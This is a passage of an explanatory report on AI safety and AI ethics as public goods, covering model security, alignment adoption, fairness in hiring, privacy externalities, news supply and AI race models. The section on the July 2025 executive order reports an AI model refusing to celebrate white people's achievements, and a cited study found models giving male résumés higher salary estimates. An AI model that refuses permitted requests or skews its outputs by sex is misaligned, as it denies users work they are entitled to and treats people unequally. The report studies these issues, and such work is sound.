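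New developers make this problem worse. Varian shows that when effort is a greater burden for some participants than for others, adding participants tends to make a system more reliable if reliability depends on their total effort, but less reliable if it depends on the weakest link, because a newcomer may find effort especially burdensome.

Even if every developer had the same level of security, there would still be a gap between what developers gain from security and what society gains. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, gives protecting models from theft as an example of a measure whose safety benefits go to society at large.

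Outsiders can strengthen a weak link, as they did in the eradication of smallpox. Eradication required every country to eliminate the disease, and Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* recounts that the last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977. By the estimates Barrett cites, about $100 million in international assistance helped produce benefits of about $1.35 billion a year. Rich countries that had long been free of smallpox gained because they could stop vaccinating. A leading AI developer might likewise gain by paying for a rival's security, although the rival may not want a competitor inspecting its systems.

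### A breakthrough that others must adopt

A breakthrough in alignment looks like a best-shot good. In *Friendly AI as a global public good*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Wulfsohn (2016) compares solving the technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI to deflecting an asteroid, which a single country could do for everyone. He applies the comparison only to the technical problems "in isolation", and he assumes that governments lead AI development, though he notes that industry led it when he wrote.

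Blomquist and colleagues also place technical breakthroughs in this category. Their examples are advances in robustness and in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification. They suggest concentrating resources on such problems while making sure everyone can use the solutions.

The asteroid comparison fails if every developer has to pay to adopt the solution. Deflecting an asteroid protects everyone, but an alignment method reduces the risk only from systems that use it. Suppose one of the three developers publishes a method that cuts a developer's annual accident risk from 2% to 0.2%. The combined risk falls from 5.9% to about 0.6% if all three adopt it, but only to about 4.2% if the inventor alone does.

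Discovering a safety technique is a best-shot good, meaning that one developer's success can supply everyone, though the safety people receive depends on each developer adopting the technique. Similarly, research in the United States produced polio vaccines that the whole world could use, but eradication still requires every country to eliminate the disease.

Whether developers adopt a safety method without outside pressure depends on the safety tax, which *What is an alignment tax?* takes to include developers' time, computing power and any loss of performance. If the tax is zero, developers have no reason to refuse the method, and one discovery can be enough. If it is high, some may not adopt the method.

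Blomquist and colleagues apply the other two categories to rules and institutions. They treat shared standards for assessing safety as an aggregate effort, which needs broad participation so that developers don't move to places with lighter rules. They treat basic safety and monitoring as a weakest link, because unsafe development in any jurisdiction could endanger everyone. These categories fit complying with rules better than writing them. A single competent body can write a good testing standard, but it makes people safer only to the extent that developers follow it.

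### What one careful developer can achieve

A careful developer that pauses its work removes its own contribution to accident risk. In the example with 2% risks, this reduces the total from 5.9% to 4%, provided nothing else changes. But its customers may move to the other two developers. If those developers expand and each one's risk rises to 3%, the total returns to 5.9%. If each risk rises only to 2.5%, the total is 4.9% and the pause still helps. Barrett describes a similar problem with pollution, called trade leakage, in which cutting emissions raises costs for a country's industries and production shifts elsewhere.

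The direction of the change therefore depends on how rivals respond, which formal models of AI races also cover. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes two possible bad outcomes. Rivals might cut back on safety to keep up, or they might keep their standards while the least cautious developers end up with the most powerful systems. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) notes that even if OpenAI removed every risk from its own systems, others might still deploy dangerous ones. Anthropic used a related argument to justify revising its safety policy in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

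A pause by the most secure developer does little to prevent theft if a less secure rival holds an equally dangerous model. Pausing safety research as well could even delay a breakthrough. A careful developer may therefore do more good by continuing that research and publishing its findings, as long as the findings don't also help others build more dangerous systems.

Some goods exist only if everyone refrains from doing something. Barrett calls this mutual restraint, and one of his examples is the non-use of nuclear weapons. Wulfsohn puts in the same category a commitment by countries not to use superintelligent AI to capture its benefits for themselves. No single country can supply this good, because other countries could still capture those benefits. Wulfsohn suggests a treaty might help create a taboo like the one against using nuclear weapons.

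If the leading developer has enough at stake, it may have reason to fund safety alone, which makes the developers a privileged group. For a good that is supplied either in full or not at all, Barrett writes the condition as B₁ > C, where B₁ is the largest benefit to any one party and C is the cost. Suppose a safety breakthrough is worth 5 to the leader, 2 to one rival and 1 to another. The leader has reason to fund it alone if it costs 4, but no developer will if it costs 6, even though it is worth 8 to the three together. The United States met Barrett's condition for polio vaccines, but no country meets it for some tropical diseases that mainly affect poor countries.

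Leadership is most promising for breakthroughs that are cheap to adopt. It can also help with accident risk if the leader accounts for most of the danger, and with security if the leader is willing to pay for safeguards at weaker companies. When no developer gains enough to act alone, a few might still gain by sharing the cost. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such a subgroup faces its own collective action problem, and withholding the good to punish outsiders would also harm the subgroup's members.

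## Whether fairness, privacy and other ethical aims are public goods

A safeguard against a pandemic protects almost everyone, but fair hiring software mainly protects people who apply for jobs. Many aims of AI ethics are like this. The people who benefit are easy to identify, and a company could serve some of them and not others. A market may still neglect these aims, for any of three reasons:

- The aim is a public good, so companies can't charge for most of the benefit.
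- The people harmed are not the customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of people whose sexual images others generate without consent.
- The people who would benefit have too little money or bargaining power to make serving them profitable.

| Aim | Kind of good | Main reason for neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring software that treats applicants fairly | Mostly excludable | Applicants are not the customers |
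| Face recognition that works equally well for all | Mostly excludable | The people misidentified are not the customers, or bring in too little money |
| Protection of personal data | Excludable for stored records, but not for what others' data reveals | Protection from inference is a public good among similar people |
| Trustworthy information environment | Close to a public good | It is a public good |

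### Fair hiring

Assessing one applicant fairly does not make another's assessment less fair, although only one of them can get the job. But fair assessment is excludable, because an employer can check its software for bias when it hires managers but not when it hires warehouse staff, and a vendor can sell a carefully tested version to some employers and a cheaper one to others.

Employers, not job applicants, choose and pay for hiring software. Employers have some reason to want it to be fair, because they lose good candidates when it wrongly rejects them. But if a hundred applicants are about equally good, unfairly rejecting one hardly affects the employer and may deprive that applicant of a career. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* describes the same problem with software that courts use to assess defendants before trial, where bias is more likely to harm the accused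 than the buyer.

A lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software, partly concerns this separation between buyers and applicants. According to *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026), the plaintiff says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him. Workday replies that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". By the company's own count, more than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). A flaw in such a widely used product could harm applicants at many employers at once, and correcting it once could help all of them.

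The evidence on whether AI models treat job applicants fairly is mixed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically White. The one model from 2023 advanced White-named applicants 2.12 percentage points more often. The 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-named applicants, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the later models also favoured women.

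Salary estimates, by contrast, favored men. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five mostly older models on 2,484 résumés, and every model gave the male versions higher average salaries, by about 1% to 3%. Part of the gap came from wording, since the male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions used words such as "empathetic". When the wording was the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. An employer therefore can't assume that a model that makes fair interview decisions will also be fair about pay.

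Employers, applicants and regulators can all free ride on published audits like these, just as developers can on published safety research.

### Face recognition

Suppose a face recognition system makes more mistakes with dark-skinned faces. Correcting this mainly helps the dark-skinned people the system scans, and the developer can include the correction in one product and leave it out of another.

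A company has more commercial reason to correct errors in facial recognition when they affect its paying customers. Someone whose phone doesn't recognise her can buy a different brand next time, but a person the police stop because of a false match never bought the system and can't switch to another.

Even customers may get a worse product if there are few of them or they have little to spend. Suppose collecting more varied photographs would cost a phone maker $5 million and bring in $2 million in extra profit. The company wouldn't do it unless the group that benefits were about three times as large. *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market* (2025) finds a similar effect of size in a theoretical model of a market for training data. Requiring balanced data can stop a small market from forming, while in large markets the cost becomes a tiny fraction of what participants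 gain.

Equal accuracy can also leave everyone worse off. *POTs* (2018) points out that a surveillance system could be completely fair with respect to skin colour and still reduce the whole population's privacy. Being able to walk down a street unidentified is closer to a public good than accurate face recognition is, and a more accurate system could make that harder.

### Personal data and what it reveals about others

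A company can protect one customer's records and not another's, so the security of stored records is excludable. But data about one person often reveals facts about other people, which economists call a data externality. If Bob sends his DNA to a testing company, the company also learns a good deal about his sister Sally.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues show in *Too Much Data* (2022) that data externalities can lead people to sell data they would otherwise keep private. In their model, a platform buys data to predict something about each person, such as how much they would pay for a product. Suppose the platform starts with 1 unit of uncertainty about each of two people, Bob and Sally, and each person's own data would remove half a unit. The platform gains 1 for every unit of uncertainty it removes, but the person concerned loses 2, so every sale does more harm than good.

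If their data is unrelated, nothing is sold. Sally wants at least 2 × 0.5 = 1 for her data, but it is worth only 0.5 to the platform.

Now suppose their data has a correlation of 0.9. Bob's data alone removes 0.405 units of uncertainty about Sally. If she sells as well, the total rises to 0.627, so her own sale reveals only another 0.222. Once Bob has sold, she will therefore accept 2 × 0.222, or about 0.44. Bob will accept the same price if Sally sells. In general, the price is

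p = v(2 − ρ²)² / (2(4 − ρ²))

where v is the value each person puts on a unit of privacy and ρ is the correlation.

| | Unrelated data | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price each accepts if the other sells | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Do they sell? | No | Yes |
| Platform's profit | 0 | 0.37 |
| Net effect on each person | 0 | −0.81 |
| Total effect | 0 | −1.25 |

The platform pays Sally for what her own sale reveals, but nobody pays her for what Bob's sale revealed, a loss of 2 × 0.405 = 0.81.

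Bob and Sally could avoid the loss if both refused to sell. At a price of 0.44, each wants to sell only if the other does. When more than one outcome is possible, Acemoglu and colleagues assume the platform gets the one it prefers. Siblings might be able to agree to refuse, but millions of strangers would find it much harder.

In this model, people may care a great deal about privacy and still give away their data for little, because they see no point in withholding data that reveals little new. This undermines the common argument that people who accept so little for their data must not care much about privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. The market works well if the people who value privacy most have data unrelated to anyone else's. Selling data can also be worthwhile overall if people value their privacy less than the platform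 values the information.

Data externalities can also be beneficial. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) mentions Google's use of search data to estimate the spread of flu. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) shows that other people's data can either raise or lower the price a customer pays. Suppose an insurer knows that some customers would pay 3 for a policy and the rest only 1. It earns more by charging a customer 3 if it thinks the chance that she would pay that much is above one in three. If another person's data raises its estimate for Sally from 30% to 40%, her price rises from 1 to 3. If the data lowers the estimate from 40% to 30%, her price falls from 3 to 1. In Sun's model, letting customers veto the use of other people's data in setting their own prices works better than either a ban or no rule.

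Sally can't protect herself from these inferences by keeping only her own data private. When Bob withholds his data, he protects her whether or not she does anything in return, so protection from inference is a public good among people with similar data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that rules have to restrict the inferences themselves, for example by forbidding certain uses of data or removing the details that make the inferences possible.

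### A trustworthy information environment

A newspaper with a paywall can't stop subscribers from telling their friends what an article said. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) argue in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* that this makes news a public good in Samuelson's sense, and that markets will typically supply too little of it. The same is true of fact-checking, because people who never paid the fact-checker still benefit when others stop repeating a false story.

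Advertising used to cover much of the cost, since accurate reporting attracted readers and readers attracted advertisers. AI systems can weaken this arrangement by answering questions with information from news sites that users then have no need to visit. In the authors' model, if all news is truthful, the amount produced is

[(1 − λ)V / c]^(1/(ε − σ))

where λ is the share of their news time that people spend away from the producers' own sites, V is the value of news to readers and c is the level of costs. The exponent depends on how quickly costs rise with output (ε) and how strongly readers respond to more news (σ). Suppose ε − σ is 1.5 and λ rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Producers then get half as much of readers' time, and the supply of news falls by about 37%. AI could prevent the fall by making news cheaper to produce, but it would have to halve the cost.

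AI may also make false stories cheaper to produce. If all readers value news equally and a false story costs half as much as a true one, the model predicts that producers will publish only the truth as long as more than half of readers can tell the difference. If a false story costs a fifth as much, more than 80% of readers must be able to tell. These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts. The model also leaves out reputation, which gives real newspapers another reason to be accurate.

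### Is protection from discrimination a right?

Under Samuelson's condition, a measure is justified if the sum of what it is worth to everyone is at least its cost. Suppose correcting a bias in hiring software would cost $3 million and is worth $2,000 to each of the 1,000 applicants it affects. The total benefit is $2 million, so the correction fails the test, though it would pass if the bias affected 2,000 applicants. But someone who believes in a right to equal treatment will say that an employer owes each applicant the correction, however many others are affected. The sum also depends on income, because a poor applicant can't pay as much for fair treatment as a rich one.

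A similar debate took place in global health during the covid-19 pandemic, when many leaders called vaccines a global public good. In *Can covid-19 vaccines be global public goods?* (The BMJ, 2021), Govind Persad and Ezekiel Emanuel object that vaccines are rival and excludable, and note that some countries had vaccinated only their own citizens and residents. They would call vaccines an entitlement or a positive right (a right to receive something). Because a true public good reaches everyone once it exists, they think the label draws attention to production and away from fair distribution. Smith and MacKellar had already warned in *Global public goods and the global health agenda* (2007) that people might use the phrase for almost anything that promotes development.

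Nivedita Saksena criticised public goods theory in a 2021 article that Blomquist and colleagues cite. The theory gives the state a role only where markets fail, and she argues that this makes the state a buyer of what companies sell. The state can then pay for vaccines without challenging the patents that limit who may produce them, or the inequalities that mean poor countries get them last. Blomquist and colleagues consider the critique particularly relevant to AI because so few countries and companies control its development. In hiring, it would mean asking why applicants have no say in whether employers use software to assess them, as well as how to get employers to buy fairer software.

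Economists can reply that someone still has to pay for a right and enforce it. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day per violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). But penalties deter employers only if officials look for violations. Enforcement also has some features of a public good. Suppose a wrongly rejected applicant could win $5,000, but a lawsuit would cost $200,000. Nobody would sue alone, but 15,000 applicants could split the cost for about $13 each. A victory would also protect future applicants who had paid nothing. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim against Workday. The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored them and has asked the court to break up the group. Mills says this would leave them to sue individually.

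The reply shows that rights don't remove the need for economics, but it doesn't show that a right disappears when protecting it costs more than it is worth to the people it protects. The two views conflict most sharply over how to spend a limited enforcement budget. An agency that can't investigate every complaint may start with the cases that affect the most people, which relies on the adding-up that the rights-based view rejects. It could instead start with the worst wrongs, even if they affect few people.

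### Does fairness also benefit everyone else?

Fair hiring might increase people's trust in employers and public institutions and make society more stable. Part of the value of fairness would then be a public good. Blomquist and colleagues include a similar view among the ideas they collected: that freedom from algorithmic discrimination is part of a wider good, human agency, whose protection "benefits all equally". They offer no measurements to support this, and the people who face discrimination surely benefit more than others.

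Researchers could test whether fairer AI makes society more trusting and stable by studying a fairness rule for hiring software that took effect in some regions earlier than in others, and comparing how trust changed in each. Audits of AI models can't answer this question, because they measure how models treat applicants, not how society responds. Researchers would need to survey people who had never applied for a job through the software, since a rise in trust among applicants alone would be a benefit to the people the rule protects. They would also need to check whether people knew about the rule, and whether trust fell among groups that believed the rule disadvantaged them. To show greater stability, they would need evidence from behaviour, such as fewer violent protests or more willingness to cooperate with public officials.

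## Whether equity measures are zero-sum

Whether an equity measure is zero-sum, meaning that one party's gain is exactly another's loss, depends mostly on whether it divides a fixed quantity or improves the quality of something. A fairer hiring process may give one applicant a job that another would otherwise have had. But a hospital can make a medical test more accurate for the patients it serves worst without making it less accurate for anyone else. People who oppose equity measures often assume that helping one group always harms another.

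### Dividing a fixed quantity or improving quality

Suppose an employer has 100 vacancies, and its software recommends 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B. The employer discovers that the software undervalues a kind of experience common in group B and corrects the fault. The split is then 60 to 40. Because there are still only 100 jobs, the ten additional jobs for group B mean ten fewer for group A.

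The total value of the work can change even when the number of jobs is fixed. If each of the ten new recruits produces $90,000 worth of work a year, and the people they displaced would have produced $80,000 each, output rises by $100,000. If the figures are reversed, it falls by $100,000. The fixed quantity may also change over time. A bank with money for 100 loans this month may lend more next year if it uses better assessments to find more people who will repay.

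A developer that trains speech recognition on more Scottish voices makes it work better for Scottish users, and the software can still understand everyone else as well as before. The developer has to pay for the recordings and may pass the cost on to its customers, but the improvement could be worth far more or far less than it costs.

### A screening test that works better for one group

Suppose a hospital has software that flags patients for a scan if they may have lung cancer. It detects 90% of cancers in group A and 70% in group B, and each group includes 1,000 people with cancer. The hospital is considering several rules.

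| Rule | Cancers found in A | Cancers found in B | Total missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 900 | 700 | 400 | 20 points |
| Equal detection at 70% | 700 | 700 | 600 | None |
| Equal detection at 80% | 800 | 800 | 400 | None |
| Minimum of 85% for each group | 900 | 850 | 250 | 5 points |

Equalising at 70% removes the gap, but it leaves another 200 people in group A undiagnosed and helps nobody in group B. This is levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. A minimum of 85% finds 150 more cancers in group B and loses none in group A, though a small gap remains. Equalising at 80% finds 100 more cancers in group B but misses 100 more in group A. The hospital could have raised group B to 80% and left group A at 90%, so missing those extra cancers in group A does nothing except narrow the gap.

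To detect more cancers in group B, the hospital would probably lower the risk score at which the software flags patients in that group, which would also send more healthy people for scans. Suppose it has to scan another 3,000 people to find the extra 150 cancers. If the scanners have spare capacity, group A loses nothing.

If the scanners are fully booked, the hospital has to take those 3,000 scans from other patients. Suppose it takes them from the lowest-risk patients in group A, one in 60 of whom has cancer. It then misses another 50 cancers in group A but finds 150 more in group B, where one in 20 of the newly scanned patients has cancer. Detection is now 85% in both groups, and the hospital finds 100 more cancers in total, so diagnoses aren't zero-sum even though the number of scans is fixed. Group A is worse off, but this isn't levelling down, because its loss allows a larger gain in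 group B.

### Why fairness software levels down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that common methods of making software fair tend to level down, meaning they make groups more equal by making some worse off. Most of these methods require some rate, such as the detection rate, to be equal across groups, but don't specify how high it should be. Engineers then choose the most accurate model that meets the requirement.

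The software loses the least accuracy by changing its least certain predictions. It therefore moves some borderline patients in group B from low risk to high risk, and some in group A from high risk to low risk, until both groups reach the same level, between their starting points. Raising group B all the way to group A's level would reduce accuracy more, because it would require changing predictions that are more certain.

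Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits. They used Fairlearn to enforce three fairness requirements on a standard dataset, and each time the worse-off group did better while the better-off group did worse. A sample from IBM's AI Fairness 360 had the same result. They also cite research on computer vision in which most fairness methods lowered the average detection rate for every group. Developers may not notice such losses, because fairness reports usually give only the gap between groups, which can shrink either because one group does better or because the other does worse. These examples show that a developer using ordinary tools can make a group worse off by accident, but not how often companies use software that does this.

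The paper proposes "minimum rate constraints" as an alternative, which set a floor for every group, like the 85% rule. In its demonstration, software raised women's rate of favourable decisions to match men's without lowering the men's rate. This reduced overall accuracy more than the usual method does, and the results came from the data used to build the model, where patterns are clearer than in new data. The demonstration also set no limit on the number of favourable decisions, which is realistic for a hospital with spare scanners but not for an employer with 100 jobs.

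The paper accepts that levelling down is sometimes justified. Someone who values equality above everything else could approve of it in any case, though few egalitarians go that far. It may also be the only way to remove an advantage that a group should never have had. For example, a college that spends lavishly on men's football may be unable to spend as much on women's teams, so equality may require cutting the football budget.

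Levelling down can also be a form of protest. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether its marriage law was valid, as a step towards letting same-sex couples marry. Jackson, Mississippi, by contrast, closed all its public swimming pools to avoid desegregating them. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could protest in the same way as Benton County, by making a model worse for the majority so that nobody would buy it until it worked for everyone. But they think such reasons rarely apply to machine learning, and least of all to cancer detection, where finding one patient's tumour needn't mean missing another's.

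European law may restrict the use of minimum rates when software makes decisions about jobs. The proposed method sets a separate cut-off score for each group. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) explains that separate cut-offs resemble quotas, because a man and a woman with the same score can get different results. The European Court of Justice allows employers to prefer an under-represented group only to break a tie between similarly qualified candidates, and only if they also consider each candidate's circumstances.

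Other methods are easier to defend. A developer can add training examples from a group its model serves badly, or include the patient's sex as an input to a heart-disease model because symptoms can differ between men and women. Weerts and colleagues argue that if such a change helps one group without reducing accuracy for the other, it doesn't give anyone preference. They warn that adding examples can distort the model's risk scores if the condition is more common in one group than another.

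### What people expect equality to cost them

Many people expect an equity measure to hurt them even when it doesn't. In *If you rise, I fall*, Brown, Jacoby-Senghor and Raymundo (2022) ran nine preregistered studies with 4,197 participants. In one, white Americans read that white homebuyers had received about $386 billion in mortgages and Latino homebuyers about $13 billion. Some then read that banks would lend Latino buyers $7.3 billion more, and others read that banks would lend them $7.3 billion less. Both groups were told that lending to white buyers would stay the same. Participants rated the effect on white buyers' chances of getting a mortgage, from −3 (greatly harm) to +3 (greatly improve). The correct answer was 0 in both cases.

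| Design | Average rating of policy that reduced inequality | Average rating of policy that increased inequality |
|---|---|---|
| No change for the advantaged group | −0.50 | +0.47 |
| Same, with a question that asked about change from the past | −0.35 | +0.72 |
| Equality benefits all of society, inequality harms it | −0.33 | +0.02 |
| Resources either limited or more than sufficient | −0.32 | +0.64 |
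| Advantaged group directly gains from equality and loses from inequality | −1.00 | +0.71 |

Telling participants that there was more than enough money made no significant difference. They still expected slight harm on average (−0.12) when they read that anyone who wanted a mortgage could have one. They saw less harm in closing a similar gap between two groups of white homebuyers (−0.13) than between white and Latino homebuyers (−0.32), although that difference was only just statistically significant.

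For the last design in the table, the researchers invented two teams, the Rattlers and the Eagles, and assigned every participant to the Rattlers. In previous weeks the Rattlers had received 126 bonuses and the Eagles 79. One proposal gave the Rattlers five more bonuses and the Eagles 50 more, and the other took away the same numbers. Participants knew their votes would decide how many bonuses the researchers paid. About 46% voted for the proposal that helped both teams, and about 42% of a separate group voted for the one that hurt both, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

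Some answers about mortgages may reflect reasonable doubts, since participants might expect extra lending to push up house prices or might not trust the banks to keep their word. The bonus game is stronger evidence because it leaves little room for such side effects, although some participants may still have been thinking about their team's lead instead of its chances. Most average ratings for equality were within half a point of zero, so the typical participant expected only mild harm.

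The researchers also surveyed 821 white and Asian voters in California before the 2020 vote on Proposition 16, which would have lifted a ban on affirmative action in public jobs and university admissions. For each point lower that voters rated the measure's effect on their group's opportunities, their odds of opposing it were nearly twice as high. This rating was more strongly linked to opposition than political orientation or any other belief the researchers measured. Brown and colleagues don't call these voters mistaken, since some applicants can lose a place because of affirmative action. The survey also doesn't establish causation, because people who already opposed the measure may have been readier to believe that it would hurt them.

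Participants' votes were easier to change than their beliefs. In another version of the bonus game, one proposal gave the Eagles 50 more bonuses and left the Rattlers' unchanged. Support for it rose from 66% when participants saw it alone to 87% when they saw it beside a proposal that took 50 bonuses from the Rattlers, but they still expected the harmless proposal to hurt them slightly. None of the nine studies involved AI, but a hospital could try the same approach by presenting a minimum detection rate alongside the option of levelling down.

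People who think in zero-sum terms can still support equity measures. *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of U.S. Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of about 20,400 US residents. Those who saw the world as more zero-sum were more likely to support redistribution and affirmative action, as well as stricter limits on immigration. This outlook stems partly from family history, according to the paper, including whether people's parents and grandparents had risen economically and whether their ancestors had been enslaved. People who believe one group grew rich at another's expense may see redistribution as returning what was taken.

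### Equity as a shared gain

Supporters of equity measures often point to the small ramps that join pavements to roads, known in the United States as curb cuts. Disabled campaigners fought for them so that people in wheelchairs could cross the street, but parents with pushchairs and travellers with suitcases use them too. Angela Glover Blackwell argues in *The Curb-Cut Effect* (2017) that policies designed for a disadvantaged group often benefit everyone.

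Some equity measures in AI plausibly benefit people outside the group they are meant to help. Better automatic captions help deaf viewers and anyone watching in a noisy room. A hospital that investigates why its software misses cancers in one group of patients may find faulty records that also affect other patients. The argument extends to the whole economy, since employers lose when prejudice keeps capable people out of work. Brown and colleagues cite an estimate that racial inequality has cost the US economy $16 trillion, although that figure can't be used to estimate how much any particular rule for hiring software would recover.

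The curb-cut effect is most likely when a measure improves quality, as a ramp does. Reserving ten jobs for group B could still benefit others if the new recruits did better work, but the applicants who lost out on those jobs would be worse off. Even early curb cuts harmed blind pedestrians by removing the edge they used to find the road. Cities later fixed this with textured paving. The promise of a shared gain may not persuade people either, since participants in the studies by Brown and colleagues expected to lose even from policies that benefited everyone.

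The argument is also hard to reconcile with the view that equal treatment is a right, because a campaign that relies on shared gains may do little for a group whose problem nobody else has.

### Equity as distortion or preference

Critics reply that equity measures can make AI worse for everyone, or help some people by treating others unfairly. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, makes both complaints. It describes an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. Users of every race get less accurate pictures as a result, so this kind of equity measure may leave nobody better off. The order also describes a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races.

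The complaint about preference is strongest when what is at stake is scarce. A man who loses a job because of his sex may be poor and may never have discriminated against anyone, and it is little comfort to him that men as a group still have most of the jobs. European judges have taken this complaint seriously. Weerts and colleagues describe a case in which an employer chose a woman over an equally qualified man because women were under-represented at that pay level. The Court of Justice ruled against the employer because its policy gave women automatic priority.

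The order applies only to large language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into them unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out how agencies are to carry out the order. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, lists this guidance as in force since March 2026 and due to lapse in December 2027.

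The complaint about distortion is convincing for historical images, which can be checked against a record, but less convincing for predictions about people, since the data may already be distorted. Weerts and colleagues give the example of software that uses patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how much care they need. If one group has had less access to doctors, its past costs will be low and the software will underestimate its needs. Replacing cost with a direct measure of illness makes the software fairer and more accurate. But if two groups really differ in a qualification that matters for a job, forcing hiring software to select them at equal rates will add errors.

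### Colorado's discrimination law

Both complaints arose in a dispute over Colorado's 2024 AI law. According to News From The States, the law required companies to assess the risks of AI used in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare, take reasonable steps to protect people from discrimination, and publish details of how they used the AI. In a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the White House objected that the law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal treatment or impact. The law firm ZwillGen called the order's approach a notable reversal, because earlier Federal Trade Commission guidance had treated biased algorithms as a legal risk for companies.

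The objection conflates a prediction with a decision. Suppose a model correctly estimates that a borrower has an 8% chance of defaulting. Changing the estimate to 6% to make two groups look alike would make it false. The lender could instead keep the accurate estimate and accept more risk from one group than from the other, though rejected borrowers could reasonably complain of preferential treatment. In another case, a lender might collect better data and find that its original estimate was wrong. A duty to take reasonable steps against discrimination doesn't by itself require a lender to falsify its predictions.

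Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement that month. In May the governor signed a replacement that covers decisions made from January 1, 2027. The old law required companies to take steps to prevent discrimination, while the new one concentrates on notice (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). It also covers record-keeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). The federal campaign continued in July, when the Trump administration issued a proposal that singled out the Colorado law even though the state had already repealed it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

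Colorado's attorney general held a hearing on the detailed rules in October. The xAI case was still going on at the time, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the rules' publication and the date they apply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

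The new duties are harder to attack as zero-sum. Telling one applicant that software helped to reject her takes nothing away from another. But notifying applicants doesn't make the software more accurate for a group it serves badly. It helps only if applicants, regulators or the company act on what they learn.

### Rich and poor countries

Countries may have the same argument over AI safety rules. Blomquist and colleagues expect developing countries to worry that safety requirements will slow their access to AI and the growth it might bring. Suppose every company has to pay $2 million for safety tests before it releases a model. That is 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, but half for a start-up in Nairobi with revenue of $4 million. The rule could drive the start-up out of business and leave the large developer with one less competitor.

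Climate negotiators faced a similar problem, because poorer countries feared that limits on emissions would stop them from industrialising. The negotiators wrote the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" into the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Under this principle, every country has a duty to protect the climate, but the duty is heavier for countries that have contributed more to the problem and can better afford to fix it.

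Governments could apply this principle to AI by requiring the strictest tests only for models that could be very dangerous. The start-up in Nairobi would then avoid most of the cost if it built, say, a crop-disease app. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is as dangerous in a poor country as in a rich one, so exempting poorer countries from security rules could create a weak link that endangers everyone, including their own citizens. For such models, rich countries could keep the standard the same and pay for the tests, as they helped pay to eradicate smallpox. Like the 85% minimum in the screening example, this would raise safety where it was lowest without lowering it elsewhere.

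Money for tests wouldn't settle every dispute, because poorer countries may also lack computing power and specialists, both of which are scarce. Blomquist and colleagues therefore want global rules to include technical training and knowledge transfer, and they want developing countries to help write those rules.

Some critics think fairness between countries matters less because safe and powerful AI could eventually make every economy much richer. Blomquist and colleagues answer that developing countries can't stake their future on that possibility. A country with no part in developing or governing AI could miss the early benefits, and would then have little say in how others shared the later ones.

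## Whether competition leads developers to neglect safety

The example of the four developers assumed that a developer could spend more on safety than its rivals without losing customers. That is unlikely in a race, because staff and computing power that go into safety can't also go into the next model. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of such races, and in most of these models, competing developers may take more risk than is best even for themselves. The models differ on whether greater danger slows the race, whether developers should know more about one another, and how much a single developer achieves by holding back. The experimental evidence comes from a game played for small sums, not from companies.

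### A race to build the first powerful AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Much of the later work refers to this model. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

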